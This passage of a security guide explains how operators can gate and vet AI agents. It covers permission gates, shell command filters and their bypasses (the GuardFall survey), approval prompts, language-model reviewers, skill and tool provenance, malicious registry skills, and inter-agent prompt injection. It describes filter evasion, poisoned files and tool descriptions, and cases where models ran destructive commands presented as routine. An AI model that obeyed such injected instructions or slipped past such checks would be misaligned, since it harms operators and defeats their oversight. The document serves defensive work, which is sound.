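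The gate also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. According to OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, code at this hook has 15 seconds to run by default, and OpenClaw blocks the call if the code crashes or runs out of time. Many other OpenClaw hooks log the error and carry on. For instance, if a filter on outgoing text fails at the `message_sending` hook, OpenClaw skips it and presumably sends the message unfiltered. Hermes Agent is similar. According to Nous Research's *Event Hooks*, Hermes logs errors in hook code and keeps running, but a shell hook that runs before a tool call can refuse the call if the hook fails.

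### Where to put the gate

Operators can put a gate in the framework's own settings, in a plugin inside its process, in a proxy outside that process, or at the service that receives the request. These options differ mainly in who can bypass them.

| Place | Who can bypass or disable it | After a framework upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Framework's settings | Anyone who can edit the configuration; operators with a session override; attackers who exploit a flaw in the check | Usually survives, but defaults and saved approvals can change |
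| Plugin in the framework's process | Anyone who can edit the configuration or the plugin; other plugins; any action that doesn't trigger the hook | Needs retesting, because the hook's behaviour can change |
| Proxy outside the framework | The proxy's administrators; an agent with another route to the service | Keeps working, but new tools may not pass through it |
| Receiving service | The service's administrators; anyone with a broader credential | Unaffected |

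The framework's own settings are the easiest permission gates to use and to undo. In OpenClaw, an authorised operator can add `/exec security=full` to a message to request that the agent run commands for that message without the allowlist. A stricter policy on the host normally overrides this request, except in gateway sessions that have full permission, which skip the approval check.

A plugin can use hooks to apply finer rules, such as allowing different tools for different senders, and add-ons like PRISM build on these hooks. But OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* points out that native plugins run inside the gateway's process, so anyone who takes over that process also controls the gate. If a plugin's author registers a hook through the wrong function, OpenClaw prints a warning and never calls the code, and some of the runtimes OpenClaw supports don't trigger every hook. Running `openclaw plugins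 inspect` with `--runtime` lists the hooks a plugin has registered, but only a test call shows that the gate blocks anything.

An upgrade can change what a permission gate does when nobody answers an approval request. In OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, a plugin could choose to allow the call in that case. By July, OpenClaw ignored that option and refused the call. This was an improvement, but it would have blocked overnight jobs that relied on the option. An operator who read the July page while running the May version would have had a worse problem, because the gate could still allow calls that nobody had approved.

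The agent can't switch off a proxy that runs under an account the agent doesn't control. But the proxy covers only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent has a shell and its own copy of the service's password, it can contact the service directly, so only the proxy should hold that password.

Every route ends at the receiving service, so a simple rule is most reliable there. For example, a read-only database login blocks deletions even if the framework fails. But the service has little information about the conversation, and its permissions may be too coarse. Slack can keep an account out of a channel, but it can't distinguish a message prompted by a colleague from one prompted by a sentence in a log. Operators can therefore set a rule at the service when its permissions can express it, and use a proxy or plugin for rules that depend on who made the request.

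### A small policy that refuses by default

Suppose the log-reading agent has three purpose-built tools and no shell. The following policy, written for this example, applies the first rule that matches.

| Rule | Call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any tool, if the sender is unknown or not on the operations team | Refuse |
| 2 | `read_log`, for the checkout or search service, from the past week | Allow |
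| 3 | `post_report`, which can post only to the operations channel | Allow |
| 4 | `restart_service`, for the checkout or search service | Ask the engineer on duty; refuse after ten minutes |
| 5 | Anything else | Refuse |

A colleague on the operations team asks what broke last night. The model requests `read_log` for the checkout service and yesterday's date. The sender passes rule 1, and rule 2 allows the call.

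The log shows the checkout service has stopped, so the colleague asks for a restart. The model requests `restart_service`, and rule 4 holds the call while the engineer on duty sees which service would restart and who asked. If the engineer approves, the gate allows that restart once.

The log also contains a sentence from an outsider that tells the agent to send the day's errors to another member of the Slack workspace. The model follows it and tries to call OpenClaw's general `message` tool with that member's ID. Rules 2 to 4 don't mention this tool, so rule 5 blocks the call. The attacker can't use `post_report` instead, because that tool has no argument for a recipient.

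The policy limits what an attacker can achieve with the injected sentence but does not detect it. The attacker can still put false statements in the report or have the agent request an unnecessary restart. Rule 1 would also block a scheduled nightly run because it has no sender. The operator would have to add an exception for that job, preferably one that allows reading and reporting but not restarts.

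It is easy to break rule 5 by accident. An OpenClaw hook can be limited to named tools, but it then won't run for a tool that someone adds later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same problem. In its documentation's example of a hook that blocks a deletion command, Claude Code skips the hook and lets the call proceed if the tool's name or the command doesn't match. According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent software checks the rules for refusal first, then those for permission, and handles everything else according to the session's safety mode. With the same rules, it may therefore refuse unknown calls in one session and allow them in another.

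### Why command filters misread commands

The example policy avoids shell commands because their text doesn't reliably show what they do. Before running a command, a shell removes quotation marks, joins broken lines, fills in variables and runs any commands nested inside it. A filter that checks the text beforehand has to account for all of these steps.

OpenClaw's allowlist had at least three flaws, which its maintainers patched between 22 and 24 February 2026. They treated them as separate bugs, but Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify it.

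| What the filter misjudged | How the shell or program behaved | Upstream fix |
|---|---|---|
| Where one part of the command ends: it misread a certain kind of line break inside quotation marks | The shell joined the lines and ran a nested command that the filter had missed | Refuse commands that contain such line breaks |
| Which program runs: it saved an approval for BusyBox, a single program that contains many small tools, including a shell | One saved approval could cover any later command run through that shell | Identify the inner tool, and save no approval if that fails |
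| Which option applies: it compared options with a list of forbidden full names | Many GNU command-line tools also accept shortened names | Expand shortened names, and refuse unknown or ambiguous ones |

The BusyBox repair needed a new module because the old code could not represent a program that contains others. A longer list of forbidden commands would not have fixed any of the three problems.

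Similar flaws kept appearing. OSV's *OpenClaw has allowlist exec-guard bypass via env -S* describes one in which a standard wrapper program hid the real command from the check, and the allowlist flaw in Claw Chain is another. OpenClaw's maintainers rated the wrapper flaw medium because they don't treat command approvals as a security boundary. An operator who uses the allowlist to restrict an agent that reads strangers' text may reasonably consider the flaw more serious.

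### The GuardFall survey

*GuardFall*, a 30 June 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, shows that the problem is widespread. The company first found it in Hermes Agent, which checked commands against about 30 patterns, and then examined ten other popular open-source agents. In each, the researchers looked for a command filter in the code and tested any they found with disguised commands. They then tried complete attacks, using material such as a poisoned project file to influence Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind the agent. They used a marker file to tell whether the harmful command had run.

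Ten of the 11 agents were vulnerable in at least one configuration, for four different reasons.

| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter matches patterns against the command's text | Hermes Agent, OpenCode, Goose | Hermes failed on all five types of disguise; OpenCode missed 16 of 16 cases and Goose 22 of 23 |
| Filter first splits the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | Cline missed 2 of 13 cases in its stricter setting and Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
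| No filter, and a person approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| Commands run in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Host protected by default, but exposed in local mode |

The headline figure is easy to misquote. Only five of the ten agents had a filter that failed, and the two container-based agents protected the host in their default setup. Adversa AI states that the attacks also needed a model that followed the injected text and a configuration that let commands run without human review. Claude refused a direct request to run a deletion command, but it carried out the same deletion when a project's build file presented it as a routine step.

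Four of the five types of bypass exploit the way shells process text, using quotation marks, variables, nested commands, or encoded text that another program decodes. The fifth uses the destructive options that many ordinary programs have, with no need to disguise the command. For example, a filter may permit `find` because it searches for files, without accounting for its ability to delete them. This type got past more of the filters than any other because catching it requires knowing what each option of each program does.

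Continue, a coding assistant, was the exception. It splits a command into words as the shell would and checks nested commands separately. It asks a person to approve any command that contains variables or pipes a program's output into an interpreter. It also blocks a short list of destructive commands, whatever the user has approved. None of the 21 disguised commands ran without permission, and in the complete attacks, Continue's default mode blocked each of the 24 harmful commands or asked for permission to run it.

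In its command-line version, the `--auto` option removes most of that protection. With it on, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and only the six on the forbidden list stayed blocked. Adversa AI calls the design sound, but that is too favorable, because its own report lists two remaining gaps: some nested commands inside quotation marks, and many of the programs with destructive options. The design also prompts users about harmless commands, including any that refer to the home folder through a variable, which gives people a reason to turn on `--auto`.

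### Narrow tools, and the work that belongs upstream

Because command filters are unreliable, an operator's best option is to give the agent narrow tools instead of a shell. In a tool such as `read_log`, the command is fixed and the model supplies only a service and a date. The tool should check both values and pass them directly to the program that reads the log, because inserting them into a shell command can reintroduce the same flaws.

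Even without a shell, a program can treat a value as one of its options. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports that attackers could run code in three popular agents by adding arguments to commands the agents had already approved. It recommends sandboxing, and separating arguments so that a program reads the model's text as data. In the example policy, choosing the service from a fixed list prevents this for the service argument.

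If an agent needs to run commands, OpenClaw's allowlist can use the `argPattern` setting to restrict a program's arguments as well as its name. A rule could permit Python to run one particular script and nothing else. Two mistakes are easy to make. A pattern that doesn't mark the start and end of the arguments also accepts longer arguments that contain a match, and a second rule that permits Python without restrictions makes the narrower rule useless.

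Operators can also weaken the allowlist by adding to it. OpenClaw has a short list of "safe" text tools, such as `head` and `wc`, that can run without their own allowlist entries. GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026) describes a flaw that affected only operators who had added an interpreter such as Python to the safe list, because OpenClaw then let it run code written directly in the command. The `autoAllowSkills` option automatically approves programs on connected devices if a skill refers to them, so it should stay off if nobody reviews the skills.

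Adversa AI suggests several stopgaps for agents with weak filters. Its top recommendation is to start the agent with a different home folder, so that commands looking for keys in the usual place find nothing. This helps against simple attacks, but the agent still runs under the owner's account, so a command that gives the full path can read the keys. A separate account is a firmer barrier. The company also warns about settings files in downloaded projects. In Aider, such a file could turn on automatic testing and run an attacker's command after the first edit the user accepted.

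Only the maintainers can fix the mismatch between how the framework's filter and its shell interpret commands. They can write a filter that interprets commands as the shell does, or run approved programs directly without a shell, as Suwansathit and colleagues suggest for anything on the allowlist. An operator could build a better filter at a hook, but would have to keep updating it as other people change the shell and the framework.

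OpenClaw has since done some of both. According to its May 2026 documentation, allowlist mode rejects nested commands and output redirection. For the "safe" text tools, OpenClaw rejects unknown options and treats arguments as literal text. Current versions also recheck an approved program just before it starts and block it if it has changed. These measures make the filter much harder to bypass, though permitted interpreters remain a gap.

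### An experiment with a four-stage gate

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) built a gate for OpenClaw and tested it with 47 attack scenarios and six models. The scenarios included disguised commands, instructions hidden in files, and attempts to read files outside the workspace or gain administrator rights. Each scenario ran with and without the gate, for up to three conversation turns.

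The gate has four stages. An allowlist lets familiar commands through quickly unless they touch sensitive files. A "semantic judge", which uses fixed rules or another model, then checks for disguised intent. The third stage compares the call with 35 risk patterns, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as more than 55. The last stage blocks high-risk tools that would run outside a sandbox. Together, the stages produce a risk level, and in the strict setting used for the tests, a person must approve anything of medium risk or above.

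| Model | Stopped without the gate | Newly stopped with the gate | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 4 scenarios | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 2 scenarios | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 8 scenarios | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 2 scenarios | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 1 scenario | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 1 scenario | 19.1% |

The gate raised the rate by 2 to 17 percentage points, while the choice of model made a difference of 66 points. Across all six models, the gate stopped 18 of the 156 attempts that succeeded without it, or about 12%. Patterns of this kind are no substitute for a model that resists manipulation.

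Even this modest benefit is uncertain. The combined rate adds newly stopped attacks to the original result, so it can't go down, even if a model accepted an attack in the second run that it had refused in the first. The paper notes that GPT's behaviour on one scenario varied between the two runs, so some of the "new" blocks could be the model's own refusals. The gate stopped 8 of the 24 attacks that GPT had let through but only 1 of DeepSeek's 39, which is strange because fixed rules should treat the same command the same way whichever model requests it. The models may have written their commands differently, but the paper does not investigate this.

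Several types of attack still got through. DeepSeek ran all three encoded commands with the gate on, although one stage was supposed to recognise them. An attack split into harmless-looking steps was hard to stop because the gate judged each call separately. On average, the defences stopped only 17% of attempts to read files outside the workspace, because the paths looked like ordinary file requests. For this, Shan and colleagues recommend a container or virtual machine as a backstop that doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

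The study excludes flaws in the framework's own code, so it does not measure protection against known vulnerabilities. An attacker who exploits a gateway flaw may never produce a tool call for the gate to examine. The 91.5% is therefore not a reason to postpone an update.

### What an approver needs to see

The test didn't include people making the approval decisions either; Shan and colleagues leave that to future work. A request for approval protects the operator only if the approver can tell what will happen and takes the time to check.

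The prompt should show the exact action and its arguments, the machine and folder it will run in, and who asked for it. OpenClaw's prompt on the Mac shows the full command, the folder, the host and the agent, and it makes invisible characters visible. Pressing Return alone doesn't approve anything, which prevents some accidental approvals. If the agent changes a command for a connected device while the person is deciding, OpenClaw discards the change and uses the stored version.

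For actions other than commands, a description of the effect is more useful than raw arguments. OpenClaw can show how many people a message will reach, whether they are outside the organisation, or how much a payment is for. The plugin or other component that requests approval must supply these facts, because OpenClaw does not infer them from the text. This protects the summary from misleading wording, but it also leaves many requests without one.

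The approval prompt, as documented, doesn't show what the agent had just read. An engineer might approve a restart that a colleague wanted and refuse the same restart if it came from a sentence in a log, but the two requests can look identical. Adversa AI similarly argues that approval prompts leave a security decision to someone who knows less about the material than the agent does. A custom gate could at least warn the approver when the session contains text from outsiders.

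It also matters who can approve a request. On Discord and Telegram, OpenClaw accepts approvals only from listed approvers. On some other channels, anyone allowed to give the agent commands in a chat can approve requests there, so the person who asked for an action may also be able to approve it. Self-approval is fine for preventing accidents, but it isn't independent review.

If nobody answers an approval request, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. Operators can choose a looser fallback, but GitLab's *GHSA-q2gc-xjqw-qp89* (2026) records a flaw in it from April. When a request timed out, the fallback could allow code that the `strictInlineEval` setting was supposed to hold for explicit approval. Keeping the fallback on "deny" is safer for any agent that runs unattended.

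### Approval fatigue and automatic reviewers

People who see many prompts for harmless actions tend to stop reading them or switch them off. The evidence is better that they switch them off. Besides the Microsoft assessment of "allow always" choices, Adversa AI reports that people commonly turn on automatic approval in build pipelines, where a prompt would leave the job hanging. SecurityWeek's coverage of GuardFall also describes automatic approval as the default in those pipelines.

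None of this measures how often someone reads a prompt carelessly and approves a harmful action. A high approval rate wouldn't show that, because most requests are harmless and people should approve them. Researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approve. Operators can run a small version of that test on their own teams with a request that looks wrong but does no damage.

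The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. In the example policy, reading a log and posting to a fixed channel never raise a prompt, so the engineer sees one only for a restart. Saved approvals also help if they are narrow. Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw's "always allow" covers the exact command in the folder where the person approved it, and older saved approvals stop working after the upgrade. If a scheduled job has a saved approval, OpenClaw asks again when the job's definition or environment changes. These approvals last until someone revokes them, unless the operator sets an expiry period.

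OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* announced automatic review, an optional mode in which commands on the allowlist run immediately and a language model reviews most of the rest. The reviewer receives the command, its arguments and folder, the host, and the names of environment variables. At launch, it could approve a single low-risk command, and anything unclear went to a person. According to the current documentation, it can also approve medium-risk commands and refuse a command outright.

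OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends this mode for coding agents. It is probably better than no review, but less clearly a good substitute for a careful person, because the announcement gives no error rate and the reviewer isn't given the conversation. The reviewer might recognise a destructive command but could easily miss an ordinary one that the user never asked for.

An attacker can also put instructions to the reviewer inside the command. OpenClaw tells the reviewer to treat the command's text as data and to call in a person if it contains instructions. Adversa AI says language-model reviewers in general have this weakness, but it did not test any. By default, OpenClaw's reviewer uses the same model as the agent, so a trick that worked on the agent may also work on the reviewer. Choosing a different model for the reviewer is an easy precaution.

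### How Claude Code compares

Claude Code is stricter by default than OpenClaw. In its Manual mode (configuration value `default`), it reviews every action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces permission rules, not the model, so an instruction in a project file can influence what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code permits.

Claude Code users can deny an entire tool, which removes it, or deny only certain calls, which leaves the tool available and blocks the calls that match the rule. Removing the tool is more reliable because Claude Code then has no command text to interpret. Similarly, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, a read-only session omits editing tools and refuses shell commands.

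The two products differ more when someone turns prompts off. Anthropic says that Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`, so a user can turn off prompts and still block specific actions. In OpenClaw, a gateway session with full permission skips the command approval checks, so any prohibition that must still apply has to be in the tool policy, which can deny the `exec` tool completely.

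Claude Code also has managed settings for organisations, which an administrator installs and user or project settings cannot override. They are useful for a company whose developers might otherwise loosen the rules to save time. An OpenClaw operator can get part of the same effect by making the configuration file read-only. Someone with administrator rights on the machine can bypass either protection.

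Centrally controlled rules can still fail to match commands correctly. According to Runtime Guard's *Why Your AI Agent's Built-In Safety Needs an Independent Enforcement Layer*, Adversa AI disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Code's deny rules stopped applying when a command contained more than 50 subcommands. Claude Code showed an ordinary approval prompt instead, with no warning that a rule had failed, so whether the command ran depended on whether someone read a very long line of text before approving it. Runtime Guard has a commercial interest in the subject, but GuardFall also mentions the flaw.

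## Checking where skills, tools and instructions come from

A permission gate examines an action when the agent requests it. By then, a malicious skill or tool description may already have shaped the agent's plan, and the request can look ordinary. Provenance checks happen earlier and examine where the material the agent loads came from. They involve three separate questions, and operators can answer some much better than others.

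| Question | Can the operator answer it? | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Is this package the one its publisher released? | Largely | Hashes, signatures and pinned versions |
| Is the publisher trustworthy? | Partly | Reading the package, checking the publisher's record, allowing only approved sources |
| Who originated this instruction? | Seldom, without upstream support | Origin labels that the framework attaches and enforces |

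An allowlist of senders shows who typed a chat message, but not who wrote the text in a file, a tool's result or a message from another agent.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different code, and for modern hashes nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. An operator who records the hash of an approved skill can therefore detect any later change to it. A matching hash doesn't show that the skill was safe when it was approved.

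A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the digital signature. Unlike a recorded hash, a signature also lets the operator check a version they have never seen. But a publisher who turns malicious, or a thief who steals the private key, can sign a harmful update that passes the check.

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public skill registry. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describes how the registry scans and evaluates each skill before listing it. The paper's diagram of this process marks signing as proposed but not yet implemented.

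According to OpenClaw's installation documentation from September 2026, OpenClaw checks newer ClawHub plugin packages against a hash that the registry supplies. This catches a damaged or substituted download, but not a package that was malicious when its author uploaded it. An attacker who controlled the registry could also replace both the package and the hash. Operators therefore need their own record of what they approved.

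### Approving skills and tool servers

Podala Narasimha recommends admitting tool servers only from an internal registry, with signed images that the system verifies before it starts them. A smaller operator can get much of the benefit from a private code repository and a few rules, which work for skills as well:

1. Copy each approved package into the repository and install only from there.
2. Pin an exact version. "Latest" can mean something different tomorrow, and a publisher can move a Git tag to other code, so a full commit identifier is safer.
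3. Record a hash of every file in the package, and keep the record where the agent's account cannot write.
4. Have a person read the contents before approving them.
5. Turn off automatic updates and treat each new version as a new package.
6. Compare the hashes when the framework loads the package, and refuse to load it if they differ.

A private copy also protects against losing the original. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible while Xiong and Zhang (2026) were studying the registry for *After the Party*, so they had to rely on a copy they had saved in March.

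Skills are often short enough to read in full. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot, the main instruction file had a median length of about 4,000 characters (roughly two pages) for skills that the registry rated clean, and only about a fifth of all skills came with other files. A reviewer should check whether the skill does what its title describes, and look for anything it downloads, any web page it consults each time it runs, any command it asks a person to run, and any scheduled tasks. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes early malicious skills whose scheduled tasks kept running after the user had removed the skill.

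OpenClaw has settings that enforce some of these rules for plugins. The `plugins.allow` list limits which plugins can run, and `security.installPolicy` can allow an installation, warn about it or block it. The `--force` option does not override a block. The defaults are looser than an approved list because OpenClaw trusts ClawHub as a source and doesn't show the warning it gives for unfamiliar npm or Git packages. It refuses community packages that the registry has blocked, but a "Review" verdict doesn't stop the installation. If an operator installs a ClawHub plugin without specifying a version, the next update will also install any newer release.

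An update can make a previously approved extension unsafe. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists updates that change an extension's behaviour in an attacker's favour among the main supply-chain risks. According to OpenClaw's April 2026 documentation, the framework warns when a newly fetched plugin no longer matches its stored hash, and the person running the update must confirm before it continues. The `--yes` option skips this confirmation, so it does not belong in an unattended update script.

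That warning covers only newly fetched copies, not a skill that changes on disk later, for instance because a manipulated agent has edited it. A short script running under another account can catch such changes by hashing the skill folder before the gateway starts and blocking the start if anything differs. The folder should also be read-only for the agent's account, because OpenClaw loads skills at the beginning of each session and the agent could otherwise alter one after the script has run.

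Pinning keeps old flaws in place along with the approved code, so someone has to follow the publishers' releases and review security fixes promptly. Reading only the differences from the approved version makes this faster, but a team that still can't keep up should probably approve fewer skills.

### A tool server that changes after approval

Many agents get tools from separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. The server describes each tool in ordinary language, and the model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so a description can carry a prompt injection. A server's owner can also change an approved tool into a malicious one, which security researchers call a "rug pull".

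This example adapts one of Podala Narasimha's attack walkthroughs. A support team approves `search_tickets`, a tool from an outside company. According to its description, the tool finds tickets by keyword. It takes a query and an optional note as arguments. A proxy between the agent and the server records a hash of the tool's name, description and argument list.

Three months later, the server's owner adds a sentence to the description telling the agent to read a configuration file before each search and put the contents in the note. Without pinning, the model reads this sentence during its next task. If it follows the instruction, it opens the file and passes the secret to `search_tickets`. A permission gate that checks only tool names allows the call because the team has approved that tool.

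With pinning, the proxy hashes the new description and compares the result with the recorded hash before the model sees the description. The hashes differ, so the proxy withholds the tool until a person has compared the two versions. A corrected spelling mistake would also trigger this review, which is a nuisance but hard to avoid. The proxy has to hash the same text that it passes to the model, because if a separate program checked the description once a day, the server could send the old version to that program and the new one to the agent.

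Pinning the description leaves several other changes undetected:

| Change | Does a pinned description catch it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or arguments | Yes | A person reviews the difference |
| An added tool with a similar name | Only if the proxy also rejects tools that nobody has approved | Check for confusing names at approval |
| New code in a server the operator runs | No | Pin and hash the server's package or image |
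| New code on a remote server | No | Send it less data; give it narrow credentials |
| Instructions hidden in the tool's results | No | Treat results as outsiders' text |

Remote servers are the hardest case because the operator never receives the code and has nothing to hash. The server's owner can leave the description unchanged and start copying every query. In Podala Narasimha's version of the attack, a network rule also stops the tool server from sending the secret out, but this works only because the server runs inside the operator's own system. When an outside company runs the server, the secret leaves as soon as the agent makes the call. Operators can run their own copy of the server if the code is available. Otherwise, they should send the remote server only data they would be willing to give its owner.

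Skills can depend on remote content too. Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill, `money-radar`, that offered financial advice and fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website each time it ran. Its instructions required the agent to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change which products the agent recommended without changing the skill or its hash. A reviewer could have noticed the fetch and rejected the skill, and a rule against contacting unlisted hosts would have blocked the fetch.

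### The yahoofinance skill

In early 2026, ClawHub listed a skill called `yahoofinance`, described as a tool for retrieving stock data. Suwansathit and colleagues found no finance functions in it. Its instruction file listed a separate utility, with a name resembling OpenClaw's, as a requirement. The instructions were for Windows users to download an archive from a GitHub account and run the program inside, and for Mac users to open a page on a text-sharing site and paste a command from it into their terminal. That command fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server.

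The agent only passed these instructions on. Because a skill's text had the same standing as the operator's own instructions, the agent presented the fake requirement as a normal setup step. The user then ran the program outside OpenClaw. This involved no tool call, so the command allowlist, approval prompt and sandbox did not apply.

A valid signature alone would not have helped, because the attacker was the publisher and could have signed the skill. The signature would have correctly shown that the file came from that account unaltered. To be protected, users would also have had to refuse skills from publishers they had no reason to trust. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* lists at least five more of that account's skills as malicious, but such a record doesn't exist until somebody has installed the first one.

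A person reading the file would have had good reasons to reject it: the finance skill required an unexplained program from a stranger's account and had no way of getting stock prices. A closed registry would have kept the skill from users until someone had read it. Automated scanners were less likely to catch it because the harmful programs were stored elsewhere and the skill itself contained little more than a plausible setup note.

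The trick kept working after it became well known. On 17 May 2026, an account published two skills for users of the trading site TradingView. Both had the same kind of fake requirement, which led to software that steals passwords from Macs. Unit 42 reported that ClawHub's automated audit passed one skill and gave no verdict on the other.

Skills from familiar publishers also need checking. Koc and colleagues describe a skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer for controlling Roku television devices. It does what it claims, but it also accepts commands through Telegram and a local connection without clear access control, and this is poorly documented. The registry rated it suspicious. The maintainer evidently meant no harm, but an operator would still want to know about those connections before installing the skill.

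### Malicious skills and what scanners find

ClawHub grew from about 33,400 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, according to Xiong and Zhang's counts. Estimates of the share that are malicious have fallen over the same period. Unit 42 cites an early February analysis by the security company Bitdefender that found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it examined. Another security company, Koi, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, and later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew.

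In Koc and colleagues' data from 31 May, ClawHub had labelled only 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) "malicious". It had labelled another 25,504 (37.8%) "suspicious", which means that someone should review them before trusting them. The malicious share is low partly because earlier skills had been removed and many harmless ones had been added. But a language model produced almost all of these verdicts and nobody has checked them all by hand, so the figure counts only the malicious skills that ClawHub recognised. The ones it missed matter more to an operator, because ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it has labelled malicious.

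The registry combines three kinds of scanner. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, static analysis looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills judged malicious and SkillSpector only 7%, because SkillSpector looks for excessive powers and poor disclosure, not known malware. About a quarter of the malicious verdicts were based on other evidence, such as the skill's origin, with no flag from any scanner.

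*Context Matters* (2026) found similar disagreement on Skills.sh, another registry. Five scanners examined 27,111 skills there, and 72% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The paper also reports that VirusTotal flagged 36% of ClawHub's skills, compared with about 8% in the registry's May data. The two studies used different snapshots and perhaps different definitions, but a gap that large is a good reason to give the date and source when quoting a flag rate.

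Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human reviewers, because scanners can agree and still be wrong. Two reviewers with security experience independently judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 of the skills. The rates below are weighted to represent the 276 skills that the sample came from.

| Scanner | Share of the human-flagged skills it caught | Share of its flags that the reviewers shared |
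|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |

The reviewers also flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They flagged anything that raised a definite concern, including privacy problems, so this figure is not a malware rate. The 276 skills also had to match an archive from March exactly, so they are not typical of a registry that has since doubled in size. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) notes that no scanner has a published detection rate for dangerous skills in ClawHub's dataset. The amount of malware that the scanners miss is therefore still unknown.

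Some attackers exploit the scanners' limits. Unit 42 describes a skill called `omnicogg` that hid a malicious command at the start of a text file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and ClawHub's audit page showed a pass for `omnicogg`. OpenClaw's deep audit also has a size limit. An operator can close this gap by rejecting any skill that contains a file too large to scan.

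Popularity is a poor substitute for review. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment. Among the skills whose text they could read, 85% contained signs of privileged actions such as running shell commands or contacting the network. If any scanner flags a skill, it is sensible to reject it or read it more closely. But passing the scans should not count as approval, since about half of the registry has no flags and that half includes the attacks the scanners missed.

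### Messages from another agent

Even if every skill has been reviewed, the agent still needs the framework to identify who is giving it an instruction. A flaw in OpenClaw's messaging between agents shows why. GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) lists the flaw as GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645, with high severity, in versions up to 2026.2.12.

Suppose one agent researches public web pages and another deploys software. The research agent reads a page containing an injected instruction and follows it, using the `sessions_send` tool to tell the deployment agent to install a package. OpenClaw stored such messages as if a person had typed them, because model providers generally require a conversation to alternate between "user" and "assistant" turns and because OpenClaw kept no other record of where a message came from.

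The fix in version 2026.2.13 kept the user turn but added a separate field for the message's origin. The field has three possible values:

- `external_user`, for a person or other outside sender
- `inter_session`, for a message from another agent session
- `internal_system`, for a message from the framework itself

When OpenClaw rebuilds the context, it puts a short marker in front of messages from other sessions to identify them to the model. The code that writes the agent's long-term memory skips these messages, so an injected instruction doesn't reappear weeks later attributed to the user. OpenClaw also rejects any origin value other than the three it supports.

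These messages stay inside the framework, so an operator running an older version could not add the label from outside. The advisory's workarounds are to disable or restrict `sessions_send`, or to make other software check a message's origin instead of relying on its role as a user turn. The affected versions stored no origin to check, so most operators could only disable the feature, which also stops agents from delegating work to each other.

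Restricting the feature was less certain to work. OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), published the same day, records that the session tools could reach more sessions than some operators had intended, so an operator might have wrongly thought two agents were separate.

Labels can also be wrong. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125275 Trust Boundary Violation in OpenClaw* (April 2026) describes a low-risk flaw in which OpenClaw treated output from background commands as trusted system events. Someone with local access could use it to place instructions in the agent's later turns. The wrong label was worse than none because it gave the attacker's text more authority than it would otherwise have had.

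### Making permission depend on origin

Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling every string that enters the context window, including channel details, skill files and tool results. The framework would then decide whether to allow a tool call based partly on the verified origin of the instruction behind it. For example, it could allow a colleague's request to restart a service but block the same request if it came from an error log.

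Checking where instructions come from addresses a common problem. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool layer to misplaced trust in who is giving the instruction. Chu classified the papers alone, so such a neat result deserves some caution, but the cases in this section fit it well.

A label, such as the marker on a message from another session, is only more text in the context window, and a model that follows injected instructions may ignore it. To enforce the label, ordinary code has to check it before the tool runs. That code can identify which labelled texts were in the window, but not which of them led the model to make the call, because the model processes all the text together and leaves no reliable record of what influenced it.

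One enforceable rule is to limit each request to the permissions of the least trusted text in the context window. A gate at a hook could then require human approval for any restart after the agent has read a log. This is safe but imprecise. The log-reading agent mostly reads outsiders' text, so nearly every restart would need approval. If the framework also counted skills as outsiders' text, a single third-party skill would restrict an agent from its first turn.

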